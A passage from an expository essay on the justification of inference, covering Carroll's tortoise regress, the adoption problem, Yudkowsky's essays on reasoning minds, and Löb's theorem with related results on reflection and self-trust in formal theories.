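But if taking the premises to support the conclusion means being able to know that they do, the condition is very hard to meet. In Boghossian's example, a music lover believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and that today is the 20th. They conclude that she is playing there. Suppose they also know that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply this knowledge, they must reason that since all such inferences are valid and theirs is one, theirs is valid. This already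 requires the ability to infer justifiably by modus ponens, which the knowledge was supposed to explain. Seeing directly that this one inference is valid would not be enough either, because they would still have to infer from its validity that they may believe the conclusion.

Wright suggested how a defender of the requirement might reply. Seeing that a conclusion follows would have to justify accepting it directly, without serving as a premise, just as seeing a blue sky justifies believing that the sky is blue. Boghossian thinks the gap between seeing that a conclusion follows and accepting it is too large for this. Dark clouds justify believing that it will rain only through an inference, even if nobody spells it out, and he thinks an inference is needed here too.

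Weaker versions of the condition also have trouble with the regress. If the taking is a belief, and the person relies on it to reach the conclusion, it looks like one more premise. The person must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which is the further claim Achilles writes down as D. If the taking is something less than a belief, such as an impression that the conclusion follows, it may still give the person a further reason, and then the same question arises about that reason. Otherwise, we need some other account of why an inference without it would be worse.

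This makes a reasonable case for what Boghossian calls blind inference, in which a person is justified in drawing an inference without being able to know anything about its justification. The taking condition might still accurately describe careful human reasoning, but it cannot be what makes every good inference good.

### A licence that includes itself

The tortoise's regress depends on each new conditional leaving itself out. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, considers what would happen if Achilles offered one that included itself:

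- C′: If A, B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

When the tortoise accepts C′ along with A and B, it grants that Z follows from everything it has accepted. In Carroll's story, it would refuse to grant this, and Achilles would have to write it down as a new premise, D. Here he doesn't need D, because the tortoise has already granted what D would say.

Conditionals that refer to themselves can cause trouble. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, the moon is cheese." Suppose it is true. Then the moon is cheese if the sentence is true, and we are supposing that it is, so the moon is cheese. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, the moon is cheese. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore the moon is cheese. This is Curry's paradox, and C′ is open to it. Simchen's repair uses two conditionals that refer to each other:

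- C₁: If A, B and C₂ are true, Z must be true.
- C₂: If A, B and C₁ are true, Z must be true.

Suppose the tortoise accepts A, B, C₁ and C₂, but does not grant that Z follows from all four. Anything that follows from some of them follows from all of them, so the tortoise also cannot grant that Z follows from A, B and C₂. But that claim is C₁, which the tortoise accepts. If we replace Z with "the moon is cheese", we can derive it from all four statements, but no longer from A and B alone.

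A sceptic may answer that the tortoise accepts C′ as a truth but not as a guide to what it should do. Simchen sees no independent reason to separate these. He argues that accepting that a licence is in force is the same as treating the behaviour as licensed. He may be right, but the tortoise could still fail to infer Z after agreeing that it may. Simchen allows for this and regards it as a question about tortoise psychology, with no sceptical consequences. On his view, a rule of inference represents a pattern of behaviour and is not an ingredient of the behaviour.

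Simchen's device stops the tortoise from demanding ever more premises, but it doesn't separate good rules from bad ones, because anyone could write the same kind of licence for modus morons.

### Acquiring a rule by accepting a statement

In *The Question of Logic*, the text of a 1974 lecture, Kripke (2024) argues that people cannot choose their basic rules, so choice is no alternative if they cannot defend those rules without using them. Kripke was objecting to Hilary Putnam's proposal to replace classical logic with a logic better suited to quantum mechanics, as a physicist might replace one theory with another. He replied that some principles are useless to anyone who does not already reason by them. He gave the example of a person who accepted that whatever is true of everything is true of each thing, but still could not tell whether an atom was extended.

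Romina Birman, who formerly published as Padro, named this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (2024), she describes adoption as a two-phase process in which a person accepts a logical principle and then, because they have accepted it, begins to infer in accordance with it. She claims that nobody can adopt certain basic principles.

Fairbank and Hlobil present the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

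1. To adopt a principle rationally, a person who does not yet infer by it must begin to do so because they accept it.
2. Beginning in this way requires them to use the principle as a premise, to work out what it implies about the case at hand, before they can make the new inference.
3. With some principles, that preliminary reasoning is itself an inference of the kind they cannot yet make.
4. People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

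Recent replies differ over which claim to give up. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) treats inferring as a skill. A coach could tell the learner when to infer what, until the learner could do it alone. Williamson (2024) likewise describes accepting a logic as gradually developing dispositions to infer. Both reject the first claim. Defenders of the adoption problem ask how a habit acquired by training is any more rational than one acquired from a pill. A possible reply is that the change is rational if the person had good reasons for accepting the principle, however the habit then came about. This seems enough for anyone who wants to reason better, though it means that accepting the principle did not produce the habit by itself.

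Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject the second claim. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second can follow this policy for a whole match without inferring each time what it requires. Boghossian and Wright add that if following a rule always took an inference, and inferring always meant following a rule, nobody could finish an inference. They also ask why a person must have the ability to apply a principle before hearing it, when hearing it might produce both abilities together.

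They nevertheless think that a different adoption problem remains. Harry, a character they borrow from Birman, has some understanding of "all". He can look at a tray and judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he does not infer anything about a particular biscuit from such a statement. Someone now gives him the rule that, for all statements of this form, he may infer any instance. Because the rule contains "all", Harry can understand it only in his limited way. If his understanding already committed him to the inference, he has discovered that commitment, not adopted a new rule. If it did not, he cannot learn the inference from the rule. Hearing the rule might still change his understanding, but the change would not come from the rule's content.

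Others reject the third claim. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the regress does not arise for every rule, or even for the rules that matter in debates about revising logic. As Fairbank and Hlobil summarize this view, anyone who can speak a language whose sentences have meaningful parts already has the skills to apply a general pattern to a case. Elijah Chudnoff similarly thinks that people can move from a principle to a particular inference by a kind of thinking that is not itself inference. Harry seems to be a counterexample only if we can imagine someone who speaks fluently but lacks these skills, which is not easy.

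Suki Finn accepts the adoption problem and gives up the fourth claim. She holds that nobody can adopt modus ponens or the rule for applying general statements, but that people can adopt every other rule. Even this would not make our logic immune to criticism. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, argues that the problem does not imply that we cannot revise logic. Fairbank and Hlobil note that it concerns only acquiring new rules, so a person might still drop an old one. Boghossian and Wright observe that people could have got a rule from biology or upbringing and still have grounds for keeping it because it has served them well.

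### Minds that already infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, reached a conclusion close to Kripke's by considering how minds are designed. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), he argues that the tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include X and "if X then Y". A rock also lacks this process, and writing more conditionals on the rock will not supply it. Since no argument can give a rock its first dynamic, he concludes that "a mind must be created already in motion".

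He extends the point to action with an invented word, "fuzzle", which labels the things a mind is to do. A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle if a toddler is there, believe that one is there, and even infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It will still do nothing unless it has a process that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. It might also prove that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without it, but the proof would change nothing unless the mind already had another process that replaces its program with any program it believes to be more fuzzle.

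A commenter named Ari objected that the tortoise would also demand a "Dynamic 2" to run the process that sends fuzzle things to the action system whenever that process applies, then a Dynamic 3 to run Dynamic 2, and so on. The reply was "Ari, dynamics don't say things; they do things." I think this fully answers the objection. Dynamic 2 would be necessary if the original process were an instruction that someone had to carry out, but in a working machine the physical parts already carry it out. Another commenter said there is no sharp line between telling a system something and setting it in motion, since a signal can reprogram some machines, and with enough work one could build a machine out of a rock. That is true, but a signal can reprogram a machine only if the machine already responds to signals.

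A later commenter made the more damaging objection that having to start somewhere does not mean "you are starting in the right place". A machine that runs modus morons or the rules for tonk is also in motion. Yudkowsky's argument explains how a reasoner can begin without an infinite series of instructions, but it gives no reason to trust the process it begins with.

Yudkowsky took up that question about a week later in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), mostly with examples from induction. Suppose someone has drawn nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If they think the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If they think the urn began with ten balls of each colour, it is 7/11. The draws alone do not determine which starting assumption to use, and some possible minds have terrible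 ones. Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a method that never works, they answer that it has never worked before. Like Haack's reasoner, they have a bad rule that supports itself, though theirs is a rule of induction.

Yudkowsky does not claim to have an argument that would convert these beings. To decide whether to trust his own brain, he uses everything he knows, including how often it makes mistakes and how it evolved. Natural selection would have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had always happened. He admits that this reasoning relies on the brain and the methods he is examining, but he rejects the alternatives of examining them with something worse or declaring some assumption off limits.

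Yudkowsky answers the obvious objection that this licenses any circular argument by contrasting his loop with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Writing on the paper involves no contact with helium, so even someone who started out believing it could not explain how it came to be right. Yudkowsky does have such an explanation for brains that evolved in a world with regularities. The contrast will not persuade the beings with the backwards rule, because his explanation relies on evidence that they read the other way. Yudkowsky says his aim is "to win", not to defeat an ideal sceptic in argument.

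His method has one advantage over a bare rule-circular argument, which is that it can reveal that the rule is bad. Haack's reasoner constructs one argument for modus morons and stops. If they went on to examine the rule using everything else they knew, they might notice the row of the truth table that refutes it, or the burst pipe. People do find faults in their reasoning this way, but they aren't guaranteed to, and a mind with bad enough rules might examine itself forever without improving.

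In his next essay, "My Kind of Reflection", Yudkowsky explained that when he wrote about using induction to support induction, he was thinking of an AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction. He argued that if we would not want the AI to remove that part, we should not call induction unjustifiable.

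## Löb's theorem and why a theory cannot prove itself sound

An AI that examined its own reasoning before rewriting it might try to establish that whatever it can prove is true. For a formal theory, this claim can be made precise. PA can describe its own proofs, so for every sentence φ it can express the claim that if φ is provable in PA, then φ, written □φ → φ. These sentences make up the soundness schema for PA, and all of them are true because PA is sound. Löb's theorem determines which of them PA proves.

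The theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, with □ now standing for provability in T:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The converse also holds, because if T proves φ, it proves every conditional with φ as its consequent, including □φ → φ. So T proves an instance □φ → φ of its soundness schema exactly when it proves φ.

### Henkin's question

Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability, and no consistent theory proves its own Gödel sentence. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He wanted to know whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or undecided. Such a sentence is true if it is provable and false otherwise, and neither option looks absurd.

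Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that there was no obvious reason to expect a single answer, since logicians can number formulas and express provability in many different ways. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on these choices. He counted a formula as expressing provability if the theory proves it of exactly the numbers of provable formulas. Henkin suggested a simple example, the formula "x is provable and x is not q", where q is the number of the sentence we get by putting q in place of x. That sentence states, among other things, that q is not q, so the theory refutes it. The formula still meets Kreisel's condition, because the only number it excludes is that of a sentence the theory does not prove. With "x is provable or x is q", the corresponding sentence is provable.

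In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two are true of the same numbers, and that Kreisel had not settled the question for the ordinary provability formula.

Martin Löb, then at Leeds, settled the question the next year by proving that Henkin's sentence is provable (Löb, 1955, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*). This follows at once from his theorem. If T proves that H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and so, by the theorem, T proves H. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

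Gödel observed in 1933 that no system containing arithmetic proves □φ → φ for every φ, because the case where φ is a contradiction would prove the system's consistency. Löb's theorem extends this from contradictions to every sentence that the system does not prove.

### Three conditions on provability

Löb's proof relies on only a few facts about □. He listed five conditions, and later logicians found that three of them are enough:

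- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

By D1, whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation with numbers that can be carried out in T. By D2, T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. Writing the proofs of φ → ψ and φ one after the other and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. By D3, T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

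D1 is a fact about T that we can establish from outside, while D3 requires T itself to prove the corresponding conditional. To show that PA satisfies D3, we have to carry out the argument for D1 inside arithmetic, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates would take about a dozen tedious pages.

D2 only describes modus ponens, so T still needs the rule itself.

### A sentence about its own provability

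The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Arithmetic has no phrase like "this sentence", so Löb used a device of Gödel's. Consider a formula with a variable, a:

- If the sentence we get by putting the number a into formula number a is provable, then φ.

This formula also has a number, f. Putting f in place of a gives a sentence that we call L. L states that if the sentence we get by putting f into formula number f is provable, then φ. The sentence we get this way is L itself. T can prove this, so it also proves L ↔ (□L → φ), where the double arrow means that each side implies the other.

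L resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives as "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." We assume that the sentence is true and infer that Santa Claus exists. We then treat this inference as a proof of the sentence, from which his existence follows without the assumption. The argument moves from the sentence's truth to what it states, and later from what it states to its truth. Both steps seem harmless for truth, but together they can be used to prove any claim.

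Provability supports fewer inferences than truth does. Once T has proved L, D1 allows it to conclude □L, but T cannot in general infer φ from □φ, or L from □L. If T uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true", it can show that if L is provable, then it is provable that Santa Claus exists. To conclude that he exists, T also needs the claim that if his existence is provable, he exists. That claim is the instance of the soundness schema that Löb's theorem takes as its hypothesis. The paradox derives his existence from no assumptions, whereas the theorem derives it only in a theory that already proves this instance.

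Löb ended his paper with the paradox, again at the referee's suggestion. He noted that the paradox doesn't use the word "not", so one can use it to test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

### The proof

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 1 and D1 |
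| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | line 6 and the supposition |
| 8 | L | line 7 and construction of L |
| 9 | □L | line 8 and D1 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

T proves the first six lines whatever φ is. The supposition is needed only at line 7, to get from □φ to φ.

Line 9 is easy to misuse. Yudkowsky (2008) set a puzzle about it in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. In classical logic, if we can prove F by assuming H, then we can prove "if H then F". Applied to Löb's theorem, this seems to give (□C → C) → C for every sentence C. If C is unprovable, then □C is false, so □C → C is true, and C would follow. Every unprovable sentence would then be true, including "2 = 1".

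The mistake is applying D1 to L at line 9. D1 applies only to sentences that T has proved outright, and L at line 8 depends on the assumption □C → C, so we cannot conclude that L is provable without it. T does prove a weaker statement, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem expressed in T's own language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this principle first appeared in the notation of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a simple logic built on this principle captures every general law of provability that PA proves and that we can state with □ and words such as "not" and "if".

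### Contradictions and false sentences

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is "0 = 1". Since T refutes "0 = 1", the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T proves "0 = 1". So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in T. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory can formalize this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T already proves φ.

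Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains what is at stake by imagining that a famous conjecture is false although nobody knows it. Pierre de Fermat, for example, wrongly believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are all prime. Let φ be Fermat's claim. Someone who did not know whether φ was true might still think it safe to say that if φ is provable, it is true.

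Suppose that T proves this cautious statement. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ. But Leonhard Euler found that the next number on the list is not prime:

2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417

T can do this multiplication, so it also proves that φ is false, and is therefore inconsistent.

PA is consistent, so it does not prove □φ → φ for Fermat's claim, even though it proves that the claim is false. To prove the implication, PA would also have to prove that the claim has no proof in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would be a proof that PA is consistent.

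T cannot refute every false sentence. If T proved the soundness instance for a false sentence it cannot refute, it would prove that sentence and be unsound, but it might still be consistent. A theory that proved the entire schema would be inconsistent, because the schema includes the instance for "0 = 1".

### Being sound without proving it

Yudkowsky summarises the theorem by saying that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is accurate if asserting soundness means proving every instance of the schema, but readers can easily take it to mean more than that.

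The theorem does not imply that PA is unsound. Every instance of the schema is true, but PA cannot prove many of them. PA does not refute any of them either, though an unsound theory may refute instances of its own soundness schema. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that it is itself inconsistent, and so refutes one such instance.

PA proves the instance of the schema for each of its own theorems. For example, it proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and therefore also proves that if this is provable, it is true. The instances it fails to prove all concern sentences that are not theorems, so Löb's theorem casts no doubt on anything PA proves. Someone working in PA can use a theorem without first proving its instance of the schema, because the theorem is already proved.

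We could even give PA a new rule that lets it infer φ whenever it has proved □φ. This would add no theorems, because PA is sound and already proves φ in every such case. Adding the conditionals □φ → φ as axioms, however, would strengthen PA considerably, since one of them implies that PA is consistent. This reverses the situation in Carroll's dialogue, where the tortoise had the statement and needed the rule.

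Löb's theorem is compatible with knowing that PA is sound. In set theory, the same argument from the natural numbers that shows PA is consistent also proves every instance of PA's soundness schema. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel described the actual limit. A person cannot consistently say of a well-defined system both that they see all its axioms and rules to be correct and that it contains all of mathematics. If they see that the axioms are correct, they also see that the system is consistent, which the system does not prove.

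Some of these misreadings may come from taking □φ to mean that PA knows φ. Whatever someone knows is true, and many logics of knowledge have this principle as an axiom. Whatever PA proves is also true, but PA cannot prove that this is so.

### Which theories the theorem covers

Löb's theorem holds for any theory whose axioms a machine can recognise, in which we can construct L, and whose provability formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3. This includes PA, set theory and many theories much weaker than PA. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, used a proof-checking program to work out which assumptions suffice for Gödel's theorems. Löb's theorem requires all three conditions, but in 1973 Robert Jeroslow proved Gödel's second theorem without D2.

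Some useful theories contain too little arithmetic for Löb's theorem to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Presburger arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence in its language, but that language is too weak to describe the theory's own proofs.

Another way around the theorem is to change what counts as provable. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a formula that is true of φ if some number encodes a proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a proof of its negation. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula is true of exactly the sentences that T proves. T can also prove that "0 = 1" is not provable in Rosser's sense. The argument starts with a number that encodes a proof that 0 is not 1, and checks that no smaller number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". This is not very reassuring, because the check would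 also succeed if T were inconsistent and the first proof of "0 = 1" had a larger number.

Limiting the length of proofs helps only in a restricted way. For a particular φ and a limit of, say, a million characters, PA can prove that if φ has a proof within the limit, then φ. It can do this by checking every possible proof within the limit, but the resulting proof is absurdly long. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to attempts to avoid this search. Roughly, suppose T has one general proof that, for every k, the statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of length at most f(k). If f grows fast enough, T then proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. So if p(k) is false for arbitrarily large k, a sound theory cannot have such a general proof.

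### Theories that prove their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard spent decades studying theories that do prove their own consistency. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard 2018) reviews the results. Each of his theories has an axiom stating that "0 = 1" cannot be proved from the theory's axioms, including this one. The licence that Simchen offered the tortoise similarly includes itself.

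Such an axiom is easy to write, using the same device as L, but a theory with the axiom proves its own consistency in one line. If the theory contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that it is inconsistent. Willard therefore weakens the arithmetic. His theories can express that z is the product of x and y, but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. As a result, they have no short proofs that very large numbers exist. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, but reaching that number by repeated doubling takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

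How much arithmetic a theory can keep while proving its own consistency depends on its rules of inference. Results by Pavel Pudlák, Solovay and others show that no natural theory of this sort with modus ponens as a rule can prove its own consistency if it also proves that every number has a next number. Some theories that don't prove this can prove their own consistency. Willard's other option is the tableau method, which looks for a contradiction by breaking sentences into their parts and has no rule of modus ponens. Some theories can prove both that no tableau proof leads from their axioms to a contradiction and that every two numbers have a sum, but they can't do so if they also prove that every two numbers have a product.

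Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, acknowledges that these theories have severe limits, which is why they do not contradict Gödel. But with a slight change of language, they can prove all of PA's theorems of a simple universal form, such as that x + y = y + x for all numbers. Willard argues that they could be of practical use, even against global warming, because engineers do not need numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the universe, but do need a formalism that can prove its own consistency. The point about large numbers is reasonable, but it is harder to see what an engineer would gain from the consistency axiom, since an inconsistent theory could contain the same axiom. The reason to believe that one of Willard's theories is consistent is his proof from outside it.

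Soundness is also a much stronger property than consistency. Suppose a theory satisfies D1 and has a Gödel sentence G, which it proves equivalent to ¬□G. If the theory proves its soundness schema, it proves □G → G. It then proves □G → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, the theory proves G, and by D1 it also proves □G, so it is inconsistent. This argument does not use D2 or D3, so giving up those conditions is not enough to let a consistent theory prove its own soundness.

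## Accepting a theory and accepting that it is sound

People who use PA generally believe that whatever it proves is true. They cannot have derived this belief from PA's axioms, because by Löb's theorem PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it proves φ. So their belief seems to go beyond PA, although it is hard to imagine accepting PA and doubting that its theorems are true.

### Implicit and explicit trust

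Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself" distinguishes three theories. Someone who works in PA trusts it implicitly: they build on its theorems without asserting that those theorems are true. Someone who works in PA+1, which is PA together with the soundness schema for PA, trusts PA explicitly. If they learn that PA proves φ, one of their axioms lets them conclude φ. They still trust PA+1 only implicitly, because the new axioms are about PA, not PA+1.

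The third theory's axioms include its own soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence and is inconsistent. Yudkowsky compared it to a person who believes something just because they thought it. "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust," he wrote in the essay, in a passage that Downes (2008) quoted.

Downes, who writes about online learning, thought this was why people need others to confirm that they have learned something. The mathematics supports him only in part. PA+1 can confirm that PA is sound, but two consistent theories cannot confirm each other's soundness. Suppose A and B each have the soundness schema for the other. If A proves φ, B can check the proof and so prove φ too. This argument can be formalized in A, so A proves that if A proves φ, then B does. A also has the axiom that if B proves φ, then φ. A therefore proves its own soundness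 schema and is inconsistent, and the same argument applies to B.

### A series with no last member

For any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, T+1 is T with the soundness schema for T, T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If these theories are consistent, each is stronger than the one before, since it proves the earlier one consistent. But a machine can recognise the axioms of T+1 as well, so Löb's theorem applies and T+1 cannot prove its own soundness either. Each step adds theorems, unlike the tortoise's endless premises, which never led to a conclusion that did not already follow from A and B.

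T+ω, the theory that combines all the finite steps, still cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Here ω is the first of the infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers, so after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Suppose T+ω proved its own consistency. The proof would have finitely many lines, so it would use only the axioms of T+n for some finite n. T+n would then prove that T+ω is consistent, and therefore that T+n is consistent, since T+n is part of T+ω. Gödel's theorem rules this out for a consistent theory. So we can add the soundness schema for T+ω to get T+(ω+1), and continue.

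Alan Turing introduced series of this kind in 1939. In a passage quoted in Halbach's *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), he observed that Gödel's theorem shows that every system of logic is incomplete but also indicates how to get a more complete one. Solomon Feferman studied the series in depth in 1962. He wrote that the axioms at each stage express "a certain trust" in the previous system, a phrase that Łełyk and Nicolai highlight in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022).

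Turing proved that this process reaches every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked for any given number. His proof relies on a trick, simplified here. We describe a list of axioms, D, as the axioms of PA plus, if some number lacks P, the statement that D is consistent. If every number has P, then D is just PA. We then add the axiom that D is consistent. In the new theory, we can prove that if some number lacked P, D would include the statement of its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Since D is consistent, every number has P. The argument is valid, but it doesn't help settle open problems, because someone who doubts that every number has P has no reason to accept that D is consistent.

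Feferman refuted a conjecture of Turing's about how much more the series would prove. He then obtained a much stronger result with a stronger schema, the uniform version, which covers all the numerical instances of a formula together: for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). If we start from PA and add this schema repeatedly, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), the ordinals needed are all below ω^(ω^ω + 1). But *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) points out that Feferman's proof, like Turing's, relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms. Feferman emphasised that this limits what the theorem tells us about knowledge.

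A more careful reasoner would continue to an infinite stage only after proving that the ordering of the stages up to it has no infinite descending sequence. Halbach reports that such a reasoner, starting from PA, can reach at least every stage below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

### Goodstein sequences

The ordinal ε₀ also appears in an example from ordinary arithmetic that shows what a reasoner confined to PA is missing. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

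| Base | Term | Written in the base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms keep growing for a long time, and the number of steps before this sequence reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein nevertheless proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends. Changing the base leaves the ordinal in the last column the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so every such sequence must end.

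Let G(n) be the statement that the sequence starting from n reaches 0. For any particular n, the ordinals all lie below some fixed ordinal smaller than ε₀, and Gentzen showed that PA can prove there is no infinite descent below any such ordinal. So PA proves G(n) for each n. The same recipe produces all these proofs, and Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that even a theory much weaker than PA can verify that the recipe always works. PA therefore also proves that for every n, G(n) is provable in PA. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that G(n) holds for every n.

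The mathematician Nik Weaver complained in 2005 that this looks irrational in a reasoner. Such a person could prove G(n) for any number you name, and would have proved that they can always do so, but would still refuse to agree that every sequence ends.

The complaint is fair if the reasoner trusts their own proofs. But "PA proves G(n) for every n" is a statement about PA, and drawing a conclusion about the sequences from it requires PA to be sound. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a theory that proves that it can itself prove every sentence, yet someone working in that theory would be unwise to conclude that every sentence is true. A reasoner confined to PA cannot show from their axioms that their own case is different.

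PA+1 does not prove Goodstein's theorem either, because its new axioms deal with one sentence at a time. Each axiom follows from a theorem of PA or from a true statement that some sentence has no proof, and such statements do not help PA prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. The uniform schema is enough to prove it. Halbach cites Feferman's result that, over PA, the schema is equivalent to the principle that if φ(n) is provable for every n, then φ(n) holds for every n. Weaver's reasoner refuses to take this step.

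### Whether acceptance brings a commitment

Feferman wrote in 1991 that the acceptability of the larger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean later called this the implicit commitment thesis. In his formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not settle, such as the statement that the theory is consistent. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) quotes Halbach's 2011 remark that many logicians find it odd, if not incoherent, to accept a theory without believing that it is consistent.

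The commitment cannot be a logical consequence in the usual sense, since the theory does not prove the statements in question. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) describes a second kind of consequence, based on the idea that a theory's rules fix what its words mean, under which PA supports its own consistency without proving it. Łełyk and Nicolai instead try to derive the commitment from two modest principles, which Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, review:

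- Invariance: if there is a simple, verifiable way to turn every proof from one list of axioms into a proof from another, accepting the second list brings every commitment that accepting the first does.
- Reflection: if a very weak theory proves that φ(n) is on the list of axioms for every n, then accepting the list commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

For any particular number n, PA proves that if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ. This is because either n encodes a proof, and φ is a theorem, or it does not, and PA can prove that it does not. Suppose we add all these conditionals to PA's axioms. Invariance implies that our commitments stay the same, because PA already proved each conditional. Reflection then commits us to the general statement that for every n, if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ. This is the soundness schema, and a similar argument gives the uniform version.

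For a theory like PA, neither principle alone leads to anything the theory does not prove, but together they yield a surprising amount. Weaver's reasoner could add every G(n) to their axioms without gaining a theorem, and Reflection would then commit them to Goodstein's theorem. The strength comes from Reflection allowing the step from every instance to the general statement, which the reasoner had declined to take. The derivation seems a good account of what someone is committed to if they already find that step natural, but it gives little to someone who does not. Cezary Cieśliński's approach, which *Reflecting on believability* discusses, has a similar rule for its notion of believability, that if every instance of a general statement is believable, so is the general statement.

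Brauer argues from certainty. Suppose someone has no mathematical grounds for doubting a theory's axioms. To doubt the claim "if φ is provable, then φ", they would need a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms and is false. In such a scenario some axiom would also have to be false, and they have no grounds for doubting any axiom. Brauer also requires that they have a description of the axioms and recognise it as describing what they accept. This excludes tricks like Turing's, where someone could accept every axiom on the list without recognising the list's description. The argument also relies on the belief that whatever follows from true axioms is true. Few people would question this, but it is a belief about the soundness of rules of inference, and a person can reason without ever having considered it.

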